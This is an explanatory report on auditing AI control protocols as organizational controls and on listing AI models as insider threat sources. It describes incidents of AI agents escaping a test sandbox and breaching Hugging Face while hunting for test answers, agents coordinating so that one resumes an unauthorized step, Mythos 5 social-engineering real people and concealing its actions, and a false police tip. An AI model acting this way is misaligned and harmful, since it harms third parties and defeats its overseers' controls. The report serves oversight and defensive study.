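# AI Control Protocols as Auditable Organizational Controls

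## Two meanings of "control" and what an audit tests

AI control protocols are safeguards that a developer places around an AI system to keep it from doing serious harm, even if the model inside it is working against the developer. They come from AI safety research and are meant for models capable enough that nobody can rule out deliberate sabotage. Some developers now describe such safeguards publicly. Once a company has stated in writing that a safeguard exists, regulators, investors or customers may want someone independent to check the statement. Auditors do this kind of checking, but they already use the word "control" in an older and different sense.

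Suppose a company uses an AI agent to write code for its products. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The company does not fully trust this agent, and it states in its risk report, "We monitor all code that the agent writes." An auditor deciding whether to sign that statement would first ask which program does the monitoring, who reads its alerts, and whether it was running in March, when the team moved the agent to a newer model. A safety researcher would ask whether the monitoring would catch the agent if it were trying to sabotage the product. Both are asking whether the company has a control, but an answer that satisfies one may not satisfy the other.

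Companies already make statements of this sort. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company allowed limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks, saw failures that its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured, and paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests, improving the model's alignment, giving users more visibility and control, and adding monitoring of whole trajectories (the full run of actions in a task). An auditor asked to confirm this account would need to know when the monitoring began, which runs it covered, and who is responsible for it.

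### Control over a model that may be hostile

In ordinary speech, controlling an AI system means being able to steer it, correct it or switch it off. AI safety researchers also use "control" more narrowly, for safeguards that should hold even if the model is hostile. They usually contrast it with alignment, the effort to give a model goals and habits that match its developers' intentions. Control researchers assume that alignment may have failed unnoticed, and ask what would limit the damage. Developers have accepted this premise, at least on paper. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide to what companies should disclose, cites OpenAI's safety framework, in which the company accepts that its safeguards must withstand a misaligned model as well as malicious people inside or outside the firm.

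In AI control, an untrusted model is one capable enough that its operator cannot rule out deliberate sabotage, even if nobody has caught it misbehaving. A trusted model is one that its operator has judged unlikely to commit sabotage, and it is usually less capable.

Four safeguards are relevant here. In trusted monitoring, a trusted model reviews an untrusted model's work. In editing, a trusted model or a person changes the untrusted model's output before anyone uses it. In resampling, the operator draws further outputs from the untrusted model and compares them. Honeypots test how the untrusted model behaves by giving it fake opportunities to misbehave.

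Honeypots differ from monitoring, editing and resampling, which can block or change the model's work before it is used. A honeypot provides information about the model but stops nothing by itself, so it improves safety only if somebody acts on that information. Delaney and colleagues sort the evidence about AI misbehavior by means, motive and opportunity, and they accordingly put honeypot results under motive and monitoring under opportunity.

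These safeguards matter most in internal deployment, when a developer uses its own AI models in its research, engineering and operations. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organization that developed it. Internally deployed models often have access to training infrastructure, proprietary code and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and outsiders have little chance to test them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, six weeks before announcing it publicly on April 7. Delaney and colleagues report that GPT-4 was in internal use for roughly six months before its launch.

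During those weeks or months, outsiders must rely almost entirely on the company's own account. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan. The company is legally bound only by what it chooses to promise, so it matters a great deal how precisely it words those promises.

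### Control as a commitment

Auditors use "control" to mean a policy or procedure. This is the definition in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the rulebook that GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, publishes for federal managers. A policy states what management expects, and a procedure is the set of actions that carry it out. Each control has an aim, called a control objective, and GAO expects managers to define their objectives in specific and measurable terms.

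An organizational control is a measure that an organization commits to, with a stated objective, a requirement, an owner and evidence. The control owner is the named person accountable for the control being in place and working. Most organizations select their controls from a control catalog, a published list such as NIST SP 800-53, which contains the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's security and privacy controls for information systems.

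Two-person approval of payments illustrates the parts of a control. The objective is to prevent any one employee from sending the company's money to a fake supplier. The requirement is that two authorized people approve every payment before it is sent. The head of treasury owns the control, and the approval log in the payment system is the evidence. The company cannot rule out that an accountant would steal, so it uses a control that does not depend on knowing whether its accountants are honest.

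The two meanings of "control" are close on this point, because auditing has always had to account for people who cheat. Under *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of financial controls at US listed companies, auditors assume that a control is usually more likely to miss fraud than honest error. But they have human cheats in mind, and treating an AI model as the threat source (the person, event or thing whose action a control should prevent, detect or limit) is a newer idea.

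### Design and operation

Design effectiveness is whether a control would meet its objective if people carried it out as written. Operating effectiveness is whether they did so throughout the period under examination. GAO adds a step between the two, implementation, to determine whether the control exists and the organization has put it into use.

Suppose the company's approval rule covers bank transfers but not checks. Even if every transfer has two genuine approvals, the control misses its objective, because anyone with the checkbook can pay a false supplier alone. This is a design fault, and following the rule carefully won't fix it. Now suppose the rule covers all payments, but in August one approver goes on vacation and leaves a password with the other. The design is sound, but the control has failed in operation, even though the August log looks just like July's.

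A log can mislead in this way, so the kind of evidence matters. The PCAOB ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control is effective. For the coding agent, a manager's statement that the monitor is always on would be weak evidence. Records of the monitor's alerts would be stronger, and rerunning the monitor on a sample of the agent's past code to see whether the same alerts appear would be stronger still.

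Design is easier to audit than operation for a payment control, but harder for a safeguard against an untrusted model. An auditor can read the payment rule, follow one payment from invoice to bank, and find most of the gaps, and PCAOB treats a walkthrough of this kind as ordinarily sufficient for judging design. Following one piece of code from the agent through the reviewing model to an engineer's desk shows that the steps connect, but it doesn't show whether the reviewing model would recognize sabotage by a more capable one, which is the safeguard's objective. The safety researcher's question about the coding agent is a question about design effectiveness, and a walkthrough is probably too weak to answer it. An auditor can't skip that question and call the safeguard effective because it ran every day, since in GAO's scheme a control cannot operate effectively unless it was effectively designed.

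It is also unclear how much risk an auditor should assign to such a safeguard. The PCAOB generally expects automated controls to carry less risk than controls that rely on a person, provided the general IT controls around them work. It also lists a control's complexity and the significance of the judgments made in operating it among the factors that affect risk. A reviewing model is automated, but each of its outputs amounts to a judgment about another party's work. Its complexity and reliance on judgment seem to matter more than its automation, because auditors trust automated controls for doing the same simple thing every time.

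Frequent model changes also make a safeguard harder to audit. Testing over a longer period gives better evidence, but when an organization used substantially different controls at different times, GAO calls for evaluating each separately. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major model releases at roughly 110 days. If a developer replaced its agent or its reviewing model that often, an auditor would have about three versions of the safeguard to evaluate each year, each with a short record.

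Auditors also promise less than a safety researcher might expect from the word "control." GAO offers reasonable, not absolute, assurance, partly because of human error, collusion and management override. Under the PCAOB standard, a control can count as effective despite some deviations. A company can survive a few payments with only one signature, but a few missed reviews may matter much more when the concern is severe harm from a hostile model. Financial auditing has no customary figure for how many missed reviews are tolerable in that case, so the number has to come from the company's written objective.

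### Audits, evaluations and safety cases

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them, and reserves "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. A model evaluation is a narrower and more familiar kind of evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. In an audit, a qualified party examines an organization's activities, records, technologies and statements to give assurance that the statements are accurate or that the organization meets a given standard.

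For the coding agent, an evaluation might report how often the reviewing model flags bad code in a test set. Even if that rate is high, the company's sentence could be false, for instance because the reviewer covers only some of the company's projects. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and take the result as settling the risk of the whole organization. Evaluations can also miss failures in the component they test. OpenAI had evaluated its long-running model before letting staff use it, but the failures that led to the pause appeared only in use.

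Audits and evaluations overlap. The auditors Brundage and colleagues describe would evaluate a company's practices as well as verify its claims. Gomez and colleagues examine how developers could set up internal audit departments that report to the board, and they include audits of whether a developer's dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behavior. An auditor may rerun an evaluation or commission a new one. The evaluation becomes part of an audit when its result bears on a claim someone has made and the person reporting the result is independent of whoever made the claim.

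Outside scrutiny of AI developers has so far been mostly evaluations. Gomez and colleagues cite tests of particular capabilities by research organizations such as METR and Apollo Research, along with general security certificates. They found little evidence, as of December 2025, that assurance covered organizational controls or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. It usually informs a decision such as whether to deploy. Delaney and colleagues recommend that a developer write a risk report whenever it deploys a substantially more capable model internally. This report would be close to a safety case, because it would argue why the model is safe to deploy.

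The safety case for the coding agent might be that the company may use it on its products because the agent could do serious damage only through the code it submits, a trusted model reviews all of that code, and engineers investigate whatever the review flags. An auditor can test the premise about review against records. The premise that submitted code is the only route to serious damage is much harder to audit, and the whole argument depends on it. An auditor who signs "We monitor all code that the agent writes" vouches for one premise of the safety case but gives no opinion on its conclusion.

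## When an AI model counts as an adversary

Any control rests on an assumption about where harm would come from. "We monitor all code that the agent writes" could describe a measure against an agent that makes mistakes, a hacker who has taken over the agent, or an agent that sabotages the code. Each of these threats would need a different monitor, and an auditor would need different evidence that the monitor was good enough.

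### Four roles for a model

A model can have four roles in a risk analysis: an asset, a component, a hijacked tool or a threat source.

When a company treats an AI model as an asset to protect, the threat source is a person, such as a hacker or a dishonest employee. Model weights are expensive to produce, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any safeguards. The company would choose encryption, limits on who can access the weights, and alarms on large transfers out of its network.

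A component is a part that may fail. The coding agent, for example, might misread a request and delete a file that engineers need. Companies guard against this much as they guard against faulty disks, by testing before each release, keeping backups, and making changes easy to undo. These measures work as long as the faults don't depend on them, as when a disk is just as likely to fail during an inspection as at any other time.

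An outsider can also hijack the model, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent will read, an attack known as prompt injection. The threat source is still human, and the usual controls are to screen what the agent reads and limit its permissions so that a hijacked agent can do little harm.

In the remaining role, the model itself is the source of the threat. Nobody outside has told it to do harm, and the harm is not a random fault. The company then needs controls that the agent cannot alter and a person or system other than the agent to judge its work. Trusted monitoring, editing, resampling and honeypots all assume the model is in this role.

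One model can have several roles at once, so anyone analyzing its risks has to specify which role they mean. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic considered only threats caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded those in which people intentionally doing harm play a central part.

### The argument for listing the model as a threat source

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

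1. Organizations choose controls against the threat sources they have listed.
2. An AI agent in internal deployment holds authorized access to the organization's systems.
3. The agent may use that access against its operator.
4. The resulting harm can match what a human insider could do.
5. So the agent belongs on the list of threat sources.

An organization's list of threat sources often determines how strong a control has to be. An accountant can catch mistyped amounts by checking each payment twice, but a company that also lists a dishonest accountant as a threat needs a second person to check. Some controls don't depend on the list. A law or a customer may require them, or they may help against several sources at once, as a backup does whether a flood, a thief or a clumsy engineer destroyed the original.

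Many agents do hold authorized access. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a policy memorandum addressed to the US government, describes models running on classified military networks and a military AI platform with over 1.3 million users. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) reports that developers increasingly use their most capable models for safety-critical tasks and to automate parts of their own research. A company could instead confine its agents to a few functions that are safe however the agents use them, as a cloud provider does with its customers. The access premise would then be false for those agents. Such limits are probably hard to sustain for an agent that does an engineer's whole job, because a human must do every task that requires access the agent lacks. Still, most companies could narrow an agent's access a good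 deal before the agent became useless.

The premise that an agent may turn its access against its operator is the most disputed. Anthropic has published case studies of agents acting against a user's instructions, including some that altered records or hid a code change. But in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (AISI is the AI Security Institute, the UK government body that tests advanced models), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab, and confirmed no instances. Two of the four frequently refused safety-related work, but operators can easily deal with open refusals because they see them at once. Anthropic likewise argued in its pilot report that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage.

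Those results cover older models than the ones that caused the worst incidents of July 2026. They also can't refute the premise, which is only that an agent may misuse its access. Four clean results do not rule out sabotage by a fifth model, and an operator who cannot rule it out has, by definition, an untrusted model. The evidence matters more for ranking the agent on the list than for deciding whether to include it. Apollo Research cautions that bad behavior in adversarial tests does not necessarily mean a model will behave the same way in deployment.

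Apollo Research also calls the insider risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the human kind. The two are plausibly alike in the types of harm they can cause, such as leaks, theft and sabotage, because these depend mostly on access. One human insider in the memorandum denied others administrative control over parts of a city's network, and an agent with the same rights could presumably do the same. The AI incidents of 2026 did much less damage than the worst human insiders have done, so the claim is based more on what agents can access than on what they have done so far.

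The argument is therefore strong for capable agents with broad access, and weak for an agent that can only reformat text in one folder.

### Faults, hijacking and intent

Some of any planning a security team has done for hijacked agents carries over. Cutting an agent's permissions limits the damage whether an attacker or the model itself is behind the action. But a filter that detects planted instructions will miss a harmful plan that arose without them, while the agent was working on a legitimate task.

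A better objection, from reliability engineers, is that many alleged attacks by models look like ordinary faults. In several security tests that Anthropic reviewed in September 2026, Claude gained unauthorized access to real computer systems after being told it was in a simulation without internet access. But a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Charnock and colleagues also trace recent incidents to weaknesses in developers' internal monitoring and containment.

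Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) combines the two readings. It blames a failure of operational security together with two alignment issues, "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Reliability engineering has good answers to a misconfigured network, but it helps less with the alignment issues because an agent determined to finish a task, unlike a disk, may respond to a new barrier by looking for another route.

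An AI model can count as an adversary without hostile intent, because insider risk does not require malice. A US government definition that Apollo Research quotes covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", although most such definitions describe the insider as a person. A different objection to the word "adversary" is that it attributes hostile intent to software without warrant. This would be a serious objection if intent were necessary, because few public incidents clearly meet Stix and colleagues' description of "scheming", in which a system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals.

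A model can reasonably count as an adversary, for a particular control, when its operator cannot rule out that the model will adapt to that control in a way that defeats the control's objective. This definition does not depend on the model's motives, because the control has to keep working whatever the reason the model's behavior changes in response to it. Doctors similarly plan for bacteria to become resistant to antibiotics without assuming that the bacteria intend harm.

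Under this definition, whether a model is an adversary depends on the control. The same coding agent can be an adversary for code review and only a component for the nightly backup, provided it cannot touch the backup. Auditors have no procedure for establishing what a model wanted, so it also helps that the definition depends on capability and behavior, which they can at least partly assess through tests and records.

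### Three incidents from July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models escaped this environment and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure, along with systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model did most of this. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organizations, separately investigated the models' behavior.

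Hugging Face was the main victim. Agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and gained credentials to its messaging platform. Some private evaluation data ended up in a public dataset. The agents also gained control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's own infrastructure was unharmed. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

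This case easily meets the definition because the models' behavior adapted to a control and defeated it, whatever was going on inside them. After an earlier episode, OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service that the agents had misused. The rebuild was complete by July 8, and agents regained internet access that day.

The agents were apparently only looking for answers to the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed among themselves. Most of the agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they kept going because they believed that the grader would demand more. They were wrong, so the intrusion did not improve their scores. OpenAI also found that one training run behind the research model had reinforced increasingly complex cheating, so some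 of the adaptation may have come from training rather than from any plan. A definition of an adversary that required a wish to harm Hugging Face would probably exclude this incident, even though the agents broke into the company's servers.

The incident also shows that an AI agent can in effect be hijacked by another agent rather than by an outsider. One agent stopped because it recognized that its next step was unauthorized, then resumed after another agent in the same set of tests told it to go ahead. Controls aimed only at outsiders would not have prevented this.

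An agent's role also depends on which organization is analyzing the risk. To Hugging Face, the agents were outside attackers, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that the company disclosed the attack before it knew who was responsible. To OpenAI, they were closer to insiders who had exceeded their authority.

Later that month, AISI had its own incident while comparing two simulated networks it uses to test models' hacking skills. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs.

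In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them to run harmful code. The people it targeted were members of the public who had no part in the test. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, though it described the margin between failure and success as narrow in several cases.

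The agent did not have to escape from its test environment to reach these people, because AISI had authorized its internet access. This case is therefore closer to insider misuse than the OpenAI case is. The match is imperfect because the agents did not attack AISI's own systems, so using access "against its operator" has to include using it against the operator's interests. The definition depends on whether the agent adapts to controls, and the relevant control here was human review of the code. The agent did adapt when someone publicly challenged the submission. It tried to make its earlier activity look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, but the review was still effective on this occasion.

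Faults also contributed here. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, and AISI had not told it to avoid social engineering. But in other runs, the agent had everything it needed and did the same thing.

AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting on real people, and follow-up experiments did not settle this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Three months after the incident, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Designing against an adversary involves the same requirement,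 and AISI adopted it without deciding what the model had intended.

The remaining incident, on July 18, was much smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and less capable model, was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved homicide, had a police tip form. Claude filled it in, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone in the area. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia police found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

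Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the false homicide tip submitted to the Philadelphia police's unsolved murder website with other actions that had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reported. That was 81 days after the tip was submitted. The police took the incident more seriously than Anthropic did and called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

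Under the definition, Haiku 4.5 was a failing component in this case rather than an adversary. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's admission that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the model had no barrier to adapt to. Treating it as an adversary might have led Anthropic to look for a more suspicious reviewer when it mainly needed a clearer rule and a monitor that would detect the form submission within days. A fault was enough to send the police a false statement, so the severity of a harm does not by itself show that a model is an adversary.

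### How a model differs from a human insider

Human insiders are the obvious precedent for treating an AI model as an adversary. Companies have long experience in controlling insiders, but only some of their methods carry over to models.

Access is the easiest difference between employees and AI agents to manage. An employee who had to request permission for every file would soon quit, so companies give people broad standing access and accept some risk. An agent can easily request each file separately. Companies can therefore choose to limit an agent's access, though they have an incentive not to, because an agent with broad access gets more done.

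Copies are harder to deal with because they share the same weights, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all. A company can dismiss one bad developer out of a hundred and keep the other 99, but if all hundred are copies of one model, removing the model removes the whole workforce. Copies also weaken any control that relies on separate people having separate interests, such as two-person approval of payments. In the OpenAI incident, agents that were supposed to work alone shared their discoveries and divided up the work. Some declined to take part, and some acted to stop a transfer of private data. Agents in the same tests therefore do not always behave alike, but a company could hardly rely on the dissenters as a control.

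Agents also work fast. In the OpenAI incident, agents found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and had high-level access to several of the company's computing clusters by July 12. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19. A quarterly review of access rights, which may be adequate for employees, would do little against agents this fast. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

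The threat of legal punishment can deter an employee from stealing, because the employee has a job, savings and liberty to lose, but it cannot deter an AI model. Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its systems to law enforcement, but a prosecutor could only pursue the people or the company behind the agents, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. The law can still make operators more careful, but controlling the model itself has to depend on prevention and detection.

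The operator does have a large advantage. It can inspect a model's records and run the model again under different conditions, whereas an employer can't rerun an employee's decision. After the incident, OpenAI applied its automated reviewer to recorded runs and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product.

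But reruns are imperfect evidence. When Järviniemi and colleagues put Mythos 5 through simulated versions of the AISI test, it frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This makes it harder to tell what it would do to people it believed were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. That seems right, because Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the people were real.

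## Why control catalogs leave out the model as an adversary

Security standards contain decades of advice about dishonest employees. Whether they also cover an AI agent with an employee's access depends on how they describe threats and whom they count as an insider, which anyone can check in their wording.

### The wording of five documents

Many organizations start from NIST's control catalog, SP 800-53, and its 2012 guide to risk assessment, SP 800-30. The guide's sample list groups threat sources as adversarial, accidental, structural or environmental. It lists software only among the structural sources, alongside storage devices and power supplies, as something that may fail. The catalog includes a control on insider threat programs, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *PM-12 Insider Threat Program*, but that control grew out of government policies on staff who handle classified information.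 NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes how the catalog applies to AI.

The other three documents are specific to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and organizations can seek certification against it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalog of 247 control objectives. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) introduces the catalog, and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) is a companion document for auditors of companies that build models. In December 2025, OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, released *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list of ten risks from AI agents.

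The table sorts these documents by the role they give the model: asset, component, hijacked tool or threat source.

| Document | Role of the model | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-30, list of threat sources | Component | NIST lists "individuals, groups, organizations, or states" as adversaries, and software only under "failures" |
| SP 800-53 | Asset or component | NIST describes the controls as a foundation for "managing risk to AI systems and components" |
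| ISO/IEC 42001 | None stated; closest to component | Bregkou describes "requirements and high-level control objectives for AI governance" |
| AI Controls Matrix | Mostly asset and hijacked tool | Bregkou lists "model weights protection" and "prompt injection attacks"; the Cloud Security Alliance also mentions "excessive or malicious agency" |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Mostly hijacked tool; threat source in one entry | Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" |

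NIST's documents leave out the model as an adversary, the AI Controls Matrix arguably does too, and OWASP's list includes it. ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to classify because it is a management system standard. An organization certified under it may decide to treat its own model as a threat source, but the standard does not require this.

Under SP 800-30, an analyst who classifies a threat source as an adversary must rate its capability, intent and targeting, but for a software failure the analyst rates only how far the effects would spread. NIST also lets organizations drop a threat event if they have identified no adversary capable of causing it. So if a company lists its coding agent as software, and no person on its list could plant a subtle flaw in a certain product, the analyst can drop that kind of sabotage, and nobody will go on to choose a control against it.

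NIST's glossary defines "threat shifting" as adversaries changing their behavior to avoid or overcome the safeguards they perceive. This is the glossary's most important idea for an untrusted model, which counts as an adversary for a given control when its operator cannot rule out that the model will adapt in this way. NIST had the concept in 2012, but it defines an adversary only as an individual, group, organization or government.

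The AI Controls Matrix comes closer. Its 13 model security controls are mainly about protecting models from people who would poison, steal or manipulate them. But the Cloud Security Alliance also tells auditors to verify that a developer's checks on model output address "excessive or malicious agency". It doesn't specify there whose malice it means, and the phrase fits an agent hijacked by an outsider as well as a misaligned one.

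Its guidance on security boundaries for agents, however, calls for auditors to evaluate the model's internal safety mechanisms, such as its tendency to refuse harmful requests, as "the first line of security boundary enforcement". This is sensible if the threat is an outsider giving the agent bad instructions, because a well-trained model will often refuse them. But if the threat is the model itself, the company would be counting the model's own good behavior as a control against it.

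### OWASP's entry on rogue agents

OWASP's tenth entry, Rogue Agents, is an exception. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes it as covering "compromised or misaligned agents" that act maliciously while appearing legitimate. The inclusion of misaligned agents matters because they need no outsider to direct them. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a security vendor's explanation of the entry, adds that it concerns how an agent behaves after it diverges from its purpose, whatever started the divergence. PointGuard describes several patterns, including agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives.

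The other nine entries mostly concern outsiders and faults, such as hidden prompts that hijack an agent's goals, poisoned memory, forged messages between agents, and errors that cascade through automated pipelines. In another entry, Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe cases in which an agent's confident explanations misled people into approving harmful actions, a risk for any safeguard that ends with a human decision.

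However, OWASP's list identifies risks and suggests mitigations. It is not a control catalog, because it doesn't set requirements that an auditor can test. It is better suited to deciding what an organization should worry about, which comes before choosing controls. A company could add the rogue-agent entry to its threat sources and then look for controls in a catalog, but the catalog might not contain any suitable ones.

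### NIST's overlays for AI

NIST is adapting its catalog to AI through overlays, which are sets of adjustments that fit existing controls to a particular technology or setting. On August 14, 2025, NIST (2025) released a concept paper proposing a series of overlays to manage cybersecurity risks in the use and development of AI. The overlays would cover generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems, and AI developers.

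The most detailed document so far is an outline for predictive AI, which NIST (2026) prepared for a January workshop. Its two examples are a model that forecasts when machines will need maintenance and one that screens job applicants. Neither is likely to sabotage the company using it, so the outline leaves open how NIST will treat agents. But its method may well shape the later overlays. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of AI attacks and mitigations, matches these to controls, and gives each control a field for the relevant attack. For example, the outline describes real-time monitoring tools that protect the model by looking for attempts to subvert it or extract information about it. An analyst who wanted a monitor to protect the company from the model would probably find no matching attack to enter in the attack field.

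NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* records that NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on October 20, 2026. An executive order of September 29 had told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The project's stated focus is still the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users, although the new name might suggest that NIST now has more dangerous systems in mind.

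NIST had not published an agent overlay by the time of the renaming. In January, it planned to release the agent volume last of five. It intended to publish drafts of the first two volumes by the fiscal quarter that ended in June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. In October, the January outline was still the latest overlay text on the project page. An agent overlay that listed the model as a threat source would close much of the gap, and the plan doesn't rule one out. NIST has asked reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks.

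### How far existing controls carry over

A developer that wants to use the four safeguards today can borrow from controls that security teams already know. Most of these controls partly apply when the insider is a model, but each includes some word or assumption that doesn't fit.

Least privilege, the principle that each user gets only the access their work requires, carries over best. NIST already extends it to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests giving separate identities to the agents that monitor models. Least privilege supports all four safeguards by limiting the damage when one of them misses something. The purpose given in the outline is to make the model available only to authorized people, but the developer of an untrusted model also has to limit what the model can reach. Applying the principle also requires each identity to have "assigned functions" from which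 someone can work out its minimum access. A payroll program has them, but a coding agent may need different files for every request.

Separation of duties is the existing control most similar to trusted monitoring and editing. A company that won't let an accountant approve their own payments can also refuse to let a coding agent approve its own code. But NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a controls-only version of SP 800-53, applies the control to the duties of "individuals", a term that doesn't fit AI models well. Two copies of one model can have separate accounts and so appear to satisfy the rule, although they share the same weights. A version for AI would have to require review by a person or a different model, because a separate account is weak evidence that the reviewer is independent.

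Output checks are also close to monitoring and editing. The Cloud Security Alliance has organizations "validate, filter, modify or block" output that matches adversarial patterns, failure patterns or unwanted behavior. Modifying output is roughly what an editing safeguard does. These checks assume that somebody can describe unwanted output in advance, which is feasible for leaked passwords or offensive text. The assumption fails for sabotaged code, which may look like ordinary code. Whoever checks it has to judge the work itself, and the control doesn't specify who is competent and trustworthy enough to do that.

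Integrity checks transfer less well. They usually detect unauthorized changes, for example by comparing a file with a known good version. If the coding agent has permission to change the file, its change is authorized, and the check will pass whether the new code is good or bad. Integrity checks are still useful for protecting the reviewing model and its instructions, because the coding agent should not have permission to change either.

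Audit logs supply much of the evidence for every safeguard. NIST includes both event logging and the review of audit records among its candidate controls for predictive AI. Logs record an agent's actions as readily as an employee's, and usually in more detail. But audit logging relies on the assumption that an account name identifies who acted, which may not hold for agents. If dozens of agents share one service account, or if an agent works under an engineer's account, reviewers can't tell from the log which of them made a change. Audit logging also relies on the weak assumption that the people or programs under review cannot write to the log. With a capable agent, a company needs an independent record, written by a system that neither the agent nor its operating team controls.

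Decoys look like AI honeypots, and security teams often call them honeypots. A typical decoy is a fake server or password that no employee has any reason to touch, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. The same procedures work for AI, with one person planting the decoy, another receiving the alert, and both keeping records. But SP 800-53 describes decoys as targets for malicious attacks, which assumes that contact is a sign of malice. An agent searching a whole codebase may open a fake password file because it opens every file. An AI honeypot therefore needs a written definition of what counts as misbehavior, which a fake server seldom needs.

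Insider threat programs are useful mainly for what happens after an alert. The insider threat control in myctrl.tools' copy of SP 800-53 requires an incident team drawn from several disciplines, and a developer that runs honeypots needs such a team to act on the results. The rest of a typical program depends more on the insider being human. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, has 22 best practices. Those on backups and system changes apply to an agent almost unaltered, and a procedure for terminating staff can become one for withdrawing a model. It is much less clear how a company would give an agent positive incentives "to align the workforce and the organization".

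Resampling has no close counterpart among these controls. Companies sometimes have two clerks enter the same data and then compare the results, but that practice relies on the clerks making mistakes independently. In resampling, all the outputs come from one untrusted model. Employers cannot rerun their staff in this way, so there was no reason to include a control for it in catalogs written for human organizations.

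NIST's January outline has a similar pattern. Its examples and candidate controls include least privilege, logging, output filtering and integrity checks, but not separation of duties, decoys or insider threat programs. The list was incomplete, and a model that predicts machine failures has little need for a decoy. But an agent overlay built from the same list would lack the controls closest to trusted monitoring and honeypots.

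### Explanations for the omission

Standards bodies seldom give reasons for what they leave out, so every explanation here involves some inference.

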